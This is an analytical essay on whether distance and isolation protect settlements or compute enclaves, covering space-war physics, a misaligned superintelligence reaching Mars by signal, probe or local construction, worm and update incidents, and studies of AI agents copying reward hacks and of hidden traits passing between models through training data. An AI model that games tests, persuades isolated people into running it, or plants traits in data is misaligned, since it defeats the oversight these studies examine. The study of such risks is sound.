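In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (November 2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. A different civilization controls each galaxy, and both have developed every technology that known physics allows. Millidge warned readers that he is not a physicist.

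Lasers are the attacker's best opening weapon. Structures around each star would collect its light and use it to power beams, which would lose very little energy in the nearly empty space between galaxies. Millidge puts the combined power of a galaxy's beams at about 10^35 watts. Blowing Earth apart takes roughly 10^32 joules, so the beams could do it in about a millisecond. (Millidge says 10 microseconds, which doesn't match his figures.) The target would have no warning, because the first light to arrive would be the beam.

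The attacker, however, sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach it. Astronomers could predict where a star will be after those 5 million years, but not where a habitat will be if it fires its engines at random.

Solid projectiles at nine-tenths of the speed of light would solve that problem, because they could carry sensors and steer. They would need no explosives, since the impact alone would destroy almost anything. But they would travel slower than light, so defenders could see them coming. Defenders could use lasers to blind the projectiles' sensors and push them slightly off course, without having to destroy them. The projectiles would then almost certainly fly on through space without hitting anything.

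Invasion ships are the least promising weapon. They must slow down on arrival, so they have to carry braking fuel and burn more fuel to accelerate it. Their exhaust would point at the defenders, who could see it for perhaps thousands of years. Millidge expects invaders to come only late in a war, as small self-replicating probes that look for gaps in a damaged defence.

A well-prepared defender would take the hydrogen out of its stars and divide it among billions of habitats as fuel for fusion reactors. The habitats would keep moving on irregular paths, with spare factories hidden among them and telescopes and lasers spread throughout the galaxy and beyond. Millidge compares attacking such a civilization to trying "to punch holes in a fog". The arrangement wastes some energy, and it slows any mind spread across many habitats because signals take longer to travel between them.

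Millidge concludes that a war of this kind would be defence-dominant, meaning that defending would take far fewer resources than attacking. The war would last millions of years and use up more of the attacker's resources than the conquered galaxy was worth. Hanson assumed a similar advantage for the first settlers of an oasis. Millidge makes exceptions for an attacker driven by hatred and for a victim too young or careless to have dispersed. He also leaves out espionage, hacking and persuasion, which might get past defences built to stop lasers and projectiles.

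A defence this strong would also protect reckless civilizations. If one galaxy's rulers were about to experiment with vacuum decay, their cautious neighbours could not stop them by force.

### How much a laser beam spreads

Every laser beam widens as it travels, an effect called diffraction. The anonymous critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* makes this one of its main objections to Millidge. If light of wavelength λ leaves a mirror or array of width D, then at distance L it covers a spot of radius

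r = 1.22 × λ × L / D.

For infrared light of one micrometer and an array 10,000 kilometers wide, the formula gives a beam radius of about 3 million kilometers after 2.5 million light-years. Millidge supposed that arrays thousands of kilometers wide could hit a spot only a few hundred kilometers across in another galaxy. Keeping the radius to 100 kilometers would take an array about twice as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a width at least fifty times greater than that, but its own formula doesn't support the figure. The array would also have to be almost solid. Astronomers can build a giant telescope from a few scattered mirrors, but a laser built that way would send most of its power outside the spot.

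Diffraction makes Millidge's laser far less efficient, but even the wider beam could ruin a planet. Only about one part in 200,000 of its light would hit Earth, yet if the beam carried the full output of a star like the Sun, that light would still be roughly 10,000 times as strong as sunlight.

Moving targets are much better protected, and the protection grows with the square of the distance. If a habitat changes its speed by just 1 meter per second after the attacker last sees it, it could be 160 billion kilometers from its expected position when a beam from Andromeda arrives 5 million years later. A beam with the power of one star, spread over everywhere the habitat might be, would be about 280,000 times weaker than sunlight. An attacker at the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, would have information only 8.4 years out of date. The habitat could move 265,000 kilometers in that time, and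 the same beam spread over that area would be more than a million times as strong as sunlight. The habitat would have to change its speed by about 1 kilometer per second to weaken the beam to about the strength of sunlight.

If the attackers in Andromeda instead spread all 10^35 watts evenly over the face of the Milky Way for a million years, each square meter would receive about as much energy in total as an hour of sunlight provides. This supports Millidge's view that distant bombardment could not wipe out a dispersed civilization.

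The critique lists other mistakes. Millidge suggested sheltering behind black holes, but a black hole's gravity would bend passing light and focus it on whatever lay behind. Dispersal would not hide habitats either, because scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones. Neither point overturns the main result, because an attacker that can see a habitat's old position still can't predict its new one. According to the critique itself, Millidge's conclusion is probably right.

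### How much warning a projectile gives

A telescope that sees a projectile being launched gives the longest possible warning. If the projectile travels at a fraction v of the speed of light from L light-years away, it takes L/v years to arrive. The light from the launch takes L years, so the warning time in years is

L × (1/v − 1).

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Warning from Andromeda | Warning from the nearest star | Warning between Earth and Mars |
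|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5 million years | 38 years | 27 minutes to 3.3 hours |
| 0.5 | 2.5 million years | 4.2 years | 3 to 22 minutes |
| 0.9 | 280,000 years | under 6 months | 20 seconds to 2.5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 25,000 years | 15 days | 2 to 14 seconds |

Defenders who missed the launch would have much less time. The critique considers a million-tonne projectile travelling at 0.9 times the speed of light, which defenders engage when it is one light-hour away. It estimates that pushing the projectile 100 kilometers off course would take about 10^20 joules, assuming the defenders have about 4,000 seconds. But light from that point takes 3,600 seconds to reach them, so they would see the projectile only 400 seconds before impact, and their beam would need time to reach it.

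That might raise the energy the defenders need about twentyfold. Even so, the attacker would have spent roughly 50,000 times as much energy accelerating the projectile. The defenders' main problem is lack of time. This is a bigger problem when the target is a planet, because a projectile aimed at Earth's center must move about 6,400 kilometers off course to miss.

Millidge acknowledges that the defenders' advantage is smaller at shorter distances. He thinks attack and defence would be much more evenly matched between neighbouring stars, with only a small advantage for defenders who disperse and keep moving. These calculations fit his view better than Ćirković's claim of an overwhelming advantage at that range.

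### Planets of one sun

Planets in the same solar system are much closer together still. The shortest warning times in the table are unrealistic for them, because a projectile launched from Mars would have to accelerate at 30,000 times Earth's gravity or more to reach nine-tenths of light speed before it hit Earth. At a more plausible 100 kilometers per second, the trip would take between 6 and 46 days, long enough for a prepared defender to respond.

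Roy seems to overstate the danger in calling a vehicle the size of the space shuttle, moving at a tenth of the speed of light, "a planet killer". A 100-tonne vehicle at that speed would carry the energy of about 11,000 megatons of TNT, around one ten-thousandth of the usual estimate for the impact that killed the dinosaurs. It could still devastate a continent, and would destroy any Mars colony it hit.

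Deudney worries most about asteroids. In Open Forum's *Planet wars*, written before NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in September 2022, he argued that deflecting an asteroid away from Earth and aiming one at Earth require essentially the same technology. He cited a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, who proposed capturing an asteroid 2 to 8 kilometers wide as the ultimate deterrent. They calculated that its impact would release several million megatons of energy.

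*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a 2024 analysis from the charity Founders Pledge, explains why asteroids would make poor weapons. (SSSB means "small solar system body".) An attacker must steer the asteroid into one small target, while a defender can push it anywhere else. The attack would take months or longer, so the political situation might change before the asteroid arrived. Al Globus, a supporter of space settlement, adds in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* that a large asteroid might not come near a particular target for hundreds of years. He considers nuclear weapons better in almost every respect, since they are smaller, more precise and easier to hide.

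These are good reasons to worry less about asteroids, but they don't make a war between planets less likely. The Founders Pledge analysis acknowledges that settling other worlds could make someone more willing to destroy Earth. It also says an advanced attacker would probably prefer lasers, which strike without warning and can be fired again.

Lasers would work well even across the widest gap between Earth and Mars, 401 million kilometers. A beam of one-micrometer light from a mirror 10 kilometers wide would have a radius of about 50 meters when it arrived. If the beam carried a gigawatt, the output of one large power station, it would be roughly 90 times as strong as sunlight at that point. Earth's clouds and thick air would give its cities some protection, and its large population would make it hard to kill everyone. A pressurized town on Mars would have only thin air above it and could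 not move out of the way.

A free-flying habitat that changed its velocity by 1 meter per second could be up to 2.7 kilometers from where the attacker had aimed after the 45 minutes or so that a signal takes to cross the gap and return. To cover that whole area at the same intensity, the attacker would need nearly 3,000 times as much power. Mobility therefore helps the defender even between planets, at least until somebody controls a large share of the Sun's energy. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are similarly shifting the advantage in Earth orbit to the defender. The comparison is limited, however, because an operator can replace a hundred lost satellites, whereas destroying even one habitat would kill the people living in it.

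Globus thinks that the fragility of settlements would make settlers careful not to provoke anyone. It might, but if either side could quickly wreck the other, it would also give each a reason to strike first, as in Torres's security dilemma. Milligan suggests that the danger from asteroid weapons could peak for a limited period, as the danger of nuclear war did, and then decline as defences improve. That could be true of other weapons too, but nobody knows how long such a period would last.

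Rob Wiblin of the research organization 80,000 Hours presented Millidge's analysis in a 2026 video and drew the hopeful conclusion that in the distant future each galaxy would stay with whoever settled it first. Wiblin added that this doesn't apply to a young civilization, which is "at a maximally vulnerable point" as long as its people live around a few predictable objects, such as Earth, Mars or a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. He thought humanity could almost certainly put backups on random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years.

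Wiblin was not very worried about the wait, because no aliens have attacked Earth in the past billion years. But that record is not evidence of how settlers from Earth would treat one another. They would have similar technology and know exactly where everyone lived, and some might have old grievances. Selection for prudence would have to begin among these first settlements, where a failing government could still destroy its neighbours as it collapsed.

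## Arguments over whether distance stops a misaligned superintelligence

Around 2012, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis visited Elon Musk's rocket factory, where Musk told him that he planned to colonize Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk was speechless, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account that draws on more than 80 interviews. Musk soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

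The remark about Mars does not appear in every account. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, quotes Hassabis on the visit and says Musk fell silent for almost a minute, but in this account Hassabis only tells Musk to add AI to his list of threats. UnHerd (2025) reported that the investor Peter Thiel later quoted Hassabis as saying "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars". Thiel added that Musk came to believe this in 2024.

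Musk had said much the same ten years earlier. When a CNBC interviewer suggested in 2014 that people could escape hostile robots by going to Mars, he answered that "the AI will chase us there pretty quickly", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. That October he again said Mars would be a poor escape route (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*).

He has since treated Mars as a way to improve the odds. In July 2026 he wrote that he had "always known that dangers from Earth will also pose dangers to Mars", in a post quoted in Basenor's *Musk on Mars* (2026). Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, explains his view by saying that a rogue AI would face the same six-month trips as people, and the same launch windows 26 months apart. Those limits roughly hold for today's spacecraft but don't apply to radio signals, and a launch window only marks when the trip takes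 the least fuel.

Musk also now expects AI to be part of the project. He told The Economist that superintelligence was inevitable and that Mars had only ever been a way to preserve consciousness, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). By October he was suggesting that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported. In December he still counted runaway AI among the threats to humanity and proposed stores of knowledge on the Moon and Mars, according to Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026). Such stores could help survivors rebuild, but they would not protect people from an AI that pursued them.

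### Three ways across

A misaligned superintelligence could reach a second settlement as a signal or a physical probe, or people there could build their own. Each possibility calls for a different safeguard.

A signal does harm only if somebody at the other end runs it or believes it. A computer on Mars might run a copy of the AI, or a small program that seizes control of the air supply. People might believe a false warning, adopt a tempting ideology or follow plans for a machine that does more than they expect. A settlement can prevent all of this by receiving no signals, and some of it by limiting how fast it receives data. An AI with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A link carrying 25 megabits per second would deliver it in about a week, while a link carrying one kilobit per second would need about 500 years. But the slow link could still deliver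 the text of a long book in a little over two hours, so it would offer little protection against persuasion or a small malicious program.

A probe needs no cooperation from its target, because it brings its own software and machinery. To stop one, a settlement has to see it coming and destroy or deflect it. The settlement might also be safe because the AI has no reason to send a probe, or because the expansion of the universe has put the settlement permanently out of the AI's reach.

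The third possibility is that settlers build a misaligned superintelligence themselves, so nothing has to cross the distance between settlements. They would take Earth's computer science with them and would probably have the same reasons to build one as people on Earth. The recent history of AI companies suggests that even people who fear the technology may build it. Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Some of its researchers left to start Anthropic, which they meant to run with much tighter controls, and in 2023 Musk told Isaacson that he was starting another company because he needed to make AI safe. According to a transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he has since said that creating OpenAI accelerated AI, which "wasn't really my intention". These companies shared staff, investors and published research, so they are a poor model of isolated settlements. But even without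 contact, a settlement could suspect that its neighbours were building a superintelligence and want to build one first.

Only a lasting ban or a reliable way to build the AI safely would prevent an isolated settlement from building a misaligned superintelligence, and distance provides neither. If the settlement has a 5 percent chance per century of building one, the chance that it does so within 2,000 years is 64 percent. News of a disaster elsewhere might frighten settlers into being more careful, but it would not reach those who had stopped listening to other settlements for fear of dangerous signals.

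### Settlements that stop listening

Ord called the risk from misaligned AI almost completely correlated across planets. Rendall doubted this in the 2024 essay criticizing Thorstad, arguing that a signal needs recipients as well as a sender, and that settlers who had left Earth to cut off contact would work hard to block outside messages.

Rendall admitted that these controls would probably leak. Twentieth-century dictatorships never fully stopped their citizens from hearing foreign broadcasts, and a superintelligence might be extremely good at getting people to tune in. It could also keep broadcasting indefinitely. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody in the settlement listens and is convinced, the settlement has a 37 percent chance of holding out for a century.

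The reply depends on the number of settlements, because only a few have to succeed. Rendall imagined ten within the solar system. If each independently has a 20 percent chance of cutting itself off for good, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will. This is a substantial answer to the danger from signals, and it provides the support needed for the weaker claim that someone will survive.

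Readers of the essay replied that an AI trying to kill people would not need a receiver. One of them wrote that an automated killer probe is far easier to send a long way than a human colony, since it carries no people to keep alive. If there is an even chance that the AI would send probes and that they would find and destroy every settlement, the chance that at least one of the ten survives falls to 45 percent. With a hundred settlements it would still be only 50 percent, because every settlement's survival depends on the same facts about the AI's goals and its probes' abilities.

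Rendall had also suggested that some settlements might last a long time after giving up modern technology, or after a cataclysm that returned them to Neolithic conditions. Another reader pointed out that living on another planet will almost certainly require technology at least as good as today's. On Mars, a return to stone tools would kill the settlers within hours, so such a settlement would need a world with breathable air. Its inhabitants would also have no telescopes to spot a probe. Rendall conceded that defence would not have the advantage in that case.

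### What the AI would want

Rendall's main answer to the threat of probes was that an AI would need "a strange set of motives" to conquer or wipe out hermits on a distant world. The reader titotal, who had argued that even Pluto was too close to be safe, partly agreed, but replied that one could also ask why an AI would kill the Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Indian Ocean and refuse contact with outsiders. One common answer is that it would want to turn all available resources into computing power, in which case it would have a use for Pluto too.

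Anyone who believes that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth because it wants resources has a strong reason to doubt that distance would protect other settlements. Such an AI need not care about humans, and within one solar system it might not have to attack them. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors, built from Mercury, would intercept most of the Sun's light before it reached Mars. The swarm would still give off heat as infrared radiation, but neither crops nor ordinary solar panels could use it, so a Martian colony that lived on sunlight would starve.

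An AI with other motives might leave the colony alone. It might kill people on Earth because they could switch it off, and then ignore settlers who couldn't. If its goal required only a limited amount of energy, it might never leave Earth. But an AI might also attack survivors to keep them from building a rival. It would then have more reason to attack settlements with advanced computing than simple ones, even though the simple ones could hardly resist.

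An AI that wanted resources would have less reason to attack a settlement soon if it were around another star. The galaxy has a hundred billion or more star systems, and empty ones are easier to take than inhabited ones. An AI that wanted as much as possible would eventually come for the inhabited system too, unless taking it would use more resources than it provided. Distance would then postpone the attack, perhaps for many thousands of years, and the outcome would depend on what the settlers had built in the meantime.

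### A superintelligence as a guard

Rendall expected the most successful hermits to have a superintelligence of their own, which would keep out hostile messages. Such an AI might also intercept probes. But a settlement that builds one takes the risk that its own AI is misaligned.

Whether building a guard AI makes a settlement safer depends on how likely the guard is to be misaligned. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside AI has a 30 percent chance of attacking and would certainly destroy an unguarded settlement, while an aligned guard would defeat it four times in five. If the guard has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and destroying the settlement, building it cuts the risk of destruction from 30 percent to about 15. If that chance is 30 percent, building the guard raises the risk to about 34 percent. The two failures may also be linked, because settlers who used the same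 methods as Earth would be most likely to get a misaligned guard in the cases where Earth's AI was also misaligned.

Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might fail to protect a civilization from a misaligned one. Stone's essay on interstellar travel predicts that destructive technology will outgrow every defence, which implies that the aligned one would fail. A commenter called Jordan had made the same argument about a galactic civilization under Rendall's essay, adding that the danger would be greatest if the misaligned AI's goal was destruction itself. Jordan assumed that destruction will always be more powerful than construction or defence and gave examples, including vacuum collapse and self-replicating robots, but no argument that the assumption holds in general.

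Rendall answered that scholars of international relations have long studied the balance between attack and defence on Earth without reaching a consensus. Most of those who find the idea useful think the balance tends to favour defence, and Rendall thought this especially plausible across interstellar distances. Another reader noted that self-replicating robots have no particular advantage as weapons over robots with more benign purposes. Self-replication alone doesn't decide who wins if both sides can build such robots.

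A similar disagreement arose in an online discussion of "Can goodness compete?" by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith asked whether good values could compete with "locust-like" ones, which favor spreading above everything else, and concluded that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition. One commenter was less worried and saw perhaps an 80 percent chance that space conflict is defence-dominant in most respects, reasoning that whoever reaches resources first could protect them with a small fraction of what they hold, while an attacker would have to send far more across a great distance. On this view, letting locust-like values compete freely might reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent.

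The 80 percent figure is a personal judgement, and another participant complained that it came with little reasoning. The commenter did offer one serious counterargument, which is that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they can't change course fast enough to dodge. A civilization would then have to accept less efficient structures to be safe.

Someone then asked how space could be defence-dominant if vacuum decay was possible. The commenter replied that "defence-dominant" referred to keeping resources from others who want them, and that vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. The commenter also put the chance that agents in our universe could trigger something like vacuum decay at about 40 percent, well above the roughly 10 percent implied by the averages in the survey of physicists.

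The 80 percent figure concerns attackers who want to take something and would decide it was not worth it, while Stone's worst case is an attacker who wants to destroy everything, so the figure contradicts Stone less directly than it seems to. A guard could be very good at holding a star system and still be unable to stop vacuum decay. An AI that wanted resources would normally have no reason to trigger vacuum decay, although it might threaten to. The safety of a guarded settlement therefore depends partly on how likely misaligned AIs are to prefer destroying things to taking them, which nobody in either discussion tried to estimate.

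### How much a head start is worth

The comparison of attack and defence also assumes the two sides are roughly equal. They might not be, because a careful settlement would presumably spend years testing its superintelligence while a reckless one switched on an untested AI and let it grow.

A simple model shows how distance could make up for that delay. Suppose each AI doubles its resources every T years, and the misaligned one starts h years earlier. It sends everything it has on a trip lasting s years, during which the defender keeps growing and the fleet doesn't. On arrival, the attacker has 2^((h − s)/T) times the defender's resources. If it needs k times as much to win, its head start must satisfy

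h > s + T × log₂(k).

Each year of travel cancels a year of head start. The table is based on three assumptions: the attacker needs ten times the defender's resources, the trip to Mars takes a month, and ships between stars travel at half the speed of light.

| Location of the defending AI | Head start needed if resources double yearly | Head start needed if resources double monthly |
|---|---|---|
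| Mars | 3.4 years | about 4 months |
| The nearest star | 11.7 years | 8.7 years |
| A star 100 light-years away | about 203 years | about 200 years |

If resources double yearly, settlers who spend five years on testing would lose on Mars but hold out at the nearest star. On Mars, their safety depends almost entirely on how fast AIs grow and how large the defender's advantage is. Between stars, travel time matters much more. This supports the stronger claim, because wide gaps could let cautious settlements survive even though testing delays them.

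Two of the model's assumptions favor the defender. The first is that a head start only makes an AI larger. An AI that is years ahead might also have a weapon or a method of persuasion that its opponent has never considered, and a tenfold advantage in resources would then matter very little. The guard would also have to avoid being corrupted by the attacker's messages, a weakness that researchers can already study in today's AI agents. The second assumption is that both sides can keep growing. On Mars they would share one Sun, and if the leader took most of its output, the defender's growth would stop.

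A defender at another star has its own supply of energy. Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to equal the Sun's entire output. Once two AIs have each reached that limit around their own stars, the earlier one no longer has more energy unless it has taken other stars. A settlement light-years away with an equal superintelligence is therefore in a fairly strong position. It has years to prepare, and an attacker that only wants resources can find some that are easier to take. The spill-over probability q could be low for that kind of AI, but it could still be close to one for an AI that wants to destroy everything and has the means.

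Without a guard, the same distance would mainly give the settlement time to prepare. If the settlement saw a fleet leave the nearest star at half the speed of light, it would have 4.2 years before the fleet arrived. It might use that time to build a superintelligence in a hurry, accepting a much higher chance of misalignment.

A settlement light-minutes away with no AI to defend it is in the worst position. Signals can reach it within minutes and probes within weeks or months, and the attacker can keep growing until it is ready to attack. In this case, titotal's view seems much better supported than Rendall's, unless the AI doesn't care what happens on Mars.

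The first settlements will probably be close to this case. In July 2026 Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he expected a self-sustaining city on Mars to take more than 20. If both forecasts are right, AI on Earth will have a head start of at least 15 years over anything the city could build for itself.

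## Evidence from computer networks and AI agents on isolated enclaves

Compute enclaves could exist decades before a city on Mars. A company or government could fill a building with servers this year and disconnect it from outside networks. Engineers have tried to isolate computers for about as long as they have connected them, so there is a record of how well isolation works without distance.

An enclave would have to cut four kinds of connection, and would lose something useful each time.

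| Connection | What it could bring in | What the enclave loses by cutting it |
|---|---|---|
| Network links | Malicious software, messages from other AI systems | Outside users, remote repair |
| People and devices | Infected drives and laptops | Visiting experts, new equipment |
| Shared suppliers | The same faulty update or chip as everyone else | Security fixes, replacement hardware |
| Shared models and training data | The same hidden traits and mistakes | The best AI systems available |

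Distance doesn't cut any of these. Two data centers that run the same software on opposite sides of the world are more likely to suffer a software disaster together than two in the same city that share neither software nor staff.

Even a nearly sealed enclave has to let some things in. Suppose it accepts one delivery a week, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying something that would ruin it. Over a century, the chance of at least one such delivery is about 41 percent. With one delivery a year, it is about 1 percent.

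### Ten minutes in 2003

On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, began to spread among machines running Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that it infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. Some 43 percent were in the United States, 12 percent in South Korea, 6 percent in China and 2 percent in Australia.

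The whole worm was 376 bytes long, about the size of a short paragraph, so it fitted into a single message. Each infected machine sent copies to random internet addresses, trying about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak. Roughly 75,000 of the internet's 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so each copy infected about 0.07 new machines per second (4,000 × 75,000 / 4.3 billion). At that rate, the number of infected machines doubles about every 10 seconds (0.69/0.07). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's first report, gives a doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

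Code Red, a 2001 worm, took 37 minutes to double in number, largely because its attempts to infect other computers had to wait for replies. The delay between planets would have slowed such a worm badly, since a signal's round trip to Mars takes 6 to 44 minutes. The Slammer worm did not wait for replies, so its copies would have reached Mars only a few minutes late.

Many sites blocked the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved their networks, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Waiting for an emergency to disconnect is therefore a poor plan for an enclave, just as closing the border after the first alarm was in the 1918 influenza pandemic.

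The separation also has to be complete. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a firewall, a filter between the company's network and the outside, that would have stopped Slammer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) explains that the worm came in through a consultant's data line, which joined the network behind the firewall. The commission had alerted plants to such links eleven months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers hadn't heard about the work that followed.

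The plant lost its display of safety information for almost five hours and its process computer for more than six. The reactor's control and protection systems kept working, so a second layer of separation held after the first had failed. Afterward the plant began to require a record of every outside connection, which suggests it hadn't kept a complete record before.

### Across a gap with no cable

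In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 8,700 centrifuges at its uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) considered Stuxnet, a program written to sabotage industrial equipment, a reasonable explanation. Motor speeds listed in its code closely matched those of Iran's centrifuges. Albright and his colleagues couldn't be certain, partly because up to 10 percent of the centrifuges broke each year anyway.

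The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so Stuxnet would have had to arrive on a removable drive, perhaps carried by a worker who didn't know the drive was infected.

Stuxnet also spread beyond its target. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had detected about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organizations. The program had to spread widely to have a good chance of infecting a drive that somebody would carry into a disconnected plant, so an attack on one enclave can harm many bystanders.

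Isolation still made a difference. Slammer crossed the world in minutes, whereas Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could have needed months to get from connected computers to the control systems. Stuxnet also failed if its purpose was to destroy all the centrifuges. Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at the University of California, concluded that the complexity of such operations makes attacks harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume. That complexity helps protect an enclave from human enemies, but an AI that could do the same planning with little effort would remove much of the protection.

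### One update, 8.5 million machines

A faulty software update, not an attack, caused the computer failure of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike, an American company, sells security software that receives frequent updates over the internet. At 04:09 UTC it released an update with an error that its automatic checks had missed, and Windows machines that received it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but TechTarget reported that the failure halted airline services and disrupted healthcare and government agencies.

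The failure did not spread from one victim to another. An airline and a hospital would have failed together even with no link between them, because both were connected to the same supplier. Many of the victims ran critical services and had paid for extra protection, and that protection was what they had in common. If such an error had been fatal, it would have selected against prudence, removing some of the more cautious organizations and sparing those that hadn't bought the protection.

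Being on Mars would not have protected a CrowdStrike customer from the faulty update. The update and its withdrawal would have arrived equally late, by up to 22 minutes, leaving the same 78 minutes in which to install it. Machines that were offline during that time escaped, as did those running Mac or Linux software. Waiting a day before installing any update would also have protected a machine. CrowdStrike later proposed sending such updates to a small group of machines first and giving customers more control over when they arrive.

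But delaying updates also carries a risk. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months before the Slammer worm appeared, and the worm infected only computers without the fix. As a compromise, ten enclaves could update one at a time, a week apart. An error that appeared within days would then affect only the first enclave, though one that went unnoticed for a year would still affect all ten.

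### Cheating among connected agents

Computer worms and software updates do the same thing everywhere they run. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also pick up behavior by reading one another's work. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

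Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade any trick to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents who had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

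The experiment closest to a world of linked enclaves used 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, but not whether it had been accepted. Vaid planted one agent in each network that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for those without one.

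Copying may not explain all of that gap, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its neighbors to cheat too. But cheating still rose sharply in other experiments where Vaid changed only what the agents saw, so copying is the most likely main cause.

The effect of the pattern of links was less clear. Cheating spread to 26 percent of agents in networks where an agent's neighbors were also linked to one another, and to 34 percent where the links were random. A difference in this direction would fit Kerr's experiments with viruses, in which short-range migration held back the most damaging strains, but Vaid's design had little statistical power to detect one.

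Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from using it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one in the record cheated. This is a problem for enclaves that want to learn from one another's accidents, because a full account of what went wrong may also show others how to do it. Warnings worked better. When honest agents in the networks told their neighbors that the test was faulty, 12 percent cheated after three rounds, compared with 30 percent otherwise.

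Several results are more encouraging for isolation. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so a planted cheater does not always start an outbreak. Of the agents who had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, so cutting off most of an agent's memory removed most of the effect.

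Models also differed in how suggestible they were. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. A network that mixed such models with more suggestible ones might contain an outbreak of cheating. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

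### Traits hidden in numbers

An enclave that refused all messages could still import problems through its training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model could pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes said the cat.

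Cloud's team attributed this to the student and teacher starting as copies of the same model. A model is a very large set of numerical weights. If the teacher then acquires a trait, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to push the student's weights in the same direction. The team found no transfer between models whose starting weights were set independently.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later tested how much the relation between teacher and student models matters, using families of small models that differed in known ways. For each pair of models, they counted how many students came to favor the teacher's animal more than any student in a comparison group did.

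| What teacher and student had in common | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model design | 14% | 2.5 points |

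Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point, but it is far stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different developers. Enclaves would gain real protection against this channel if they built their models independently, but hardly any if they all adapted the same free model, even if they never exchanged another message after they were founded.

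Some kinds of data can affect even unrelated models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers used a model to select examples from an existing collection of ranked answers. Training on these examples made several different models more likely to flatter users or misbehave.

Inspecting the data for suspicious content may not help either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favorite animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points when it contradicted the preference. An enclave would do better to find out which model wrote the data and test that model.

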